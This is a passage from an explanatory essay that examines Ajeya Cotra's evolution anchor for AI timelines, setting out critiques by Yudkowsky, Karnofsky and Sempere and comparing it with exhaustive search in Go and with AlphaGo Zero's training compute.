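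Today's seven billion human brains do nearly as much computing as all the nematodes, but for most of evolutionary history there were no humans. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as having about as much computing power as a worm. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the computation nematodes perform has no bearing on how humans evolved. If so, her estimate could still be a valid upper bound, because including irrelevant computation only makes a bound looser. But it would depend on the number of worms, so a hundred times as many worms would make it a hundred times higher without making the design of an intelligent brain any harder to find.

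*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* checks Cotra's total against the energy available. It finds upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations from calories and 6 × 10⁴⁰ from the energy brains consume, both a little below her figure. A bound from Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 10,000 to a million times looser. The first two bounds suggest that 10⁴¹ is reasonable for brains, though perhaps somewhat high.

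Cotra expected researchers to do better than evolution. Population sizes depended on the food supply, not on how many animals an efficient search would need. Survival was also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal could die of bad luck. She also compared evolution with AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10²³ FLOP, which all the animals in her estimate would together perform in a hundredth of a second. If evolution's efficiency were a good guide, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. She gave about a 10% chance that a transformative model would need more compute than the evolution anchor predicts, and said that 25% would also be defensible.

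### Can anyone know the speed-up?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky thinks that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how fast people learn about intelligence, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first. Yudkowsky writes that "we know almost nothing" about the third. Different designs use the same resource differently, so the amount one design uses is a poor guide to how much another needs. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once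 computers can draw 20 watts.

He gives a reason why a computer could need less computation than a brain. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person recognizes at a glance has to take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of operations in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence, each using the result of the last. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one with the same total number of operations, but the reverse isn't generally true, so some tasks may need far less computation on a chip. This is a good argument for the direction of the difference, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is. Yudkowsky makes the same point about forecasts.

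Yudkowsky also applies Cotra's halving time to the past. If the compute needed had been halving every two to three years, researchers using methods from before deep learning should have been able to match the results of 2021 with roughly 50 times as much compute. That seems very unlikely, since some of those results may have been out of reach with any amount of compute. Cotra could reply that she treated such breakthroughs separately and meant the halving time only for incremental improvements. In that case, a forecast that extrapolates incremental improvements will give too late a date whenever a breakthrough occurs.

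Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, thinks this criticism mistakes the purpose of the estimate. His post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats the calculation as a limit on how late transformative AI is likely to be. Once somebody can afford an expensive way to build it, it is plausible that somebody will have built it, either that way or more cheaply. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky called the result a "soft upper bound", which doesn't require anyone to know what the cheaper method would be or how much it would save.

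An upper bound has to come from a method that works. Yudkowsky suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Language models have since gone well past that level, but training them to reason step by step contributed, so this isn't a clean test of his suspicion. Evolution is a safer basis for a bound because it did produce intelligence, though that may have been luck. If most planets with as many animals as Earth never produce an intelligent species, a second run of evolution of the same size would probably fail, even though anyone able to make the estimate would live on a planet where the first run succeeded.

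Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky denies that anyone can get a median date from these quantities, and Karnofsky says he mainly wants a limit. But Cotra's report does produce a median. She argued that her probabilities should in principle be too low, because the model follows only one route, but she thought other distortions roughly canceled this out and recommended treating the probabilities as a central estimate. Yudkowsky's criticism applies to that reading. An upper bound of 10⁴¹ operations is compatible with a true requirement of 10²⁵ or 10⁴⁰, and the date depends on which is correct.

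### The cost of a world

Rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating some of the environment animals evolved in, such as food, predators, weather and other animals. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepts Cotra's figure for brains but objects that it leaves out this environment. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* also argues that Cotra's bound may be "vastly understated".

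How much computation this adds depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be. A commenter on the forum version of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor”* thinks the worms hardly matter and imagines one graphics card for each of 10 billion human-sized creatures. At 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per card, enough for nearly photorealistic scenery, the total is 5 × 10²⁴ a second. That is half of what Cotra allows for brains, so including it would barely change the estimate. The commenter also thinks that optimizing the simulation could reduce the computation it needs by a factor of a million.

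But realistic scenery may not be enough, because evolution also worked through chemistry, disease and the growth of bodies from single cells. Simulating every molecule would take vastly more computation than simulating all the brains. Nobody knows which details mattered, so the figure of 10⁴¹ is an upper bound only if an environment that takes fairly little computation would do. Cotra knew that she had left some things out, such as the computation needed to simulate the DNA of early animals. She also expected researchers to improve on evolution, and she left the estimate unchanged partly so that the two errors would offset each other.

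The omission affects the halving time as well. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for the simulated brains, but not for the world around them. If simulations of environments improve more slowly than training methods, the compute needed for the evolution route will fall more slowly than that for training ordinary neural networks, although Cotra gave the evolution route one of the shortest halving times.

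### What the size of Go revealed

Go is a useful comparison because we know how much computation both exhaustive search and a method that works would need. The board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷². Just over 1% of them are legal. The computer scientist John Tromp finished counting the legal ones in 2016 and found about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰. A program that worked out the winner from every legal position would need at least that many operations.

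AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games it played against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A game lasts around 200 moves, the program evaluated about 1,600 positions for each move, and each evaluation took roughly 17 billion operations. Over 4.9 million games, that comes to about 3 × 10²² operations, and exhaustive search would need nearly 10¹⁴⁸ times as many.

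Part of that factor comes from an easier goal. Exhaustive search would give perfect play, while AlphaGo Zero only had to be better than people. Most AI forecasts are also about matching or beating humans rather than finding the best possible answer.

Before any strong Go program existed, forecasters could infer from the number of positions that a perfect player was possible in principle and that nobody would ever build one by checking every position. Both conclusions were correct and useful, but they were as consistent with a practical program needing 10²² operations as with one needing 10⁶⁰. A forecaster who started from the operations needed for exhaustive search, and assumed that number would halve every two years, would have needed 491 halvings and expected AlphaGo Zero in about a thousand years.

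Nobody made that forecast, and treating Cotra's evolution anchor as equivalent to it would be unfair. Evolution kept what worked and varied it rather than trying every possible genome, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned than to exhaustive search. The room for improvement over evolution is therefore probably much smaller than 10¹⁴⁸, but we can't tell from this example how much smaller.

The number of positions didn't even predict which games computers would master first. Go played on a small 9 × 9 board has about 10³⁸ legal positions, compared with roughly 10⁴⁴ or 10⁴⁵ for chess. Yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, about ten years before programs began to beat professionals at 9 × 9 Go. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning, so a program can look a few moves ahead and compare the resulting positions. Go has no equally simple rule, so programmers had to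 find other ways to judge a position.
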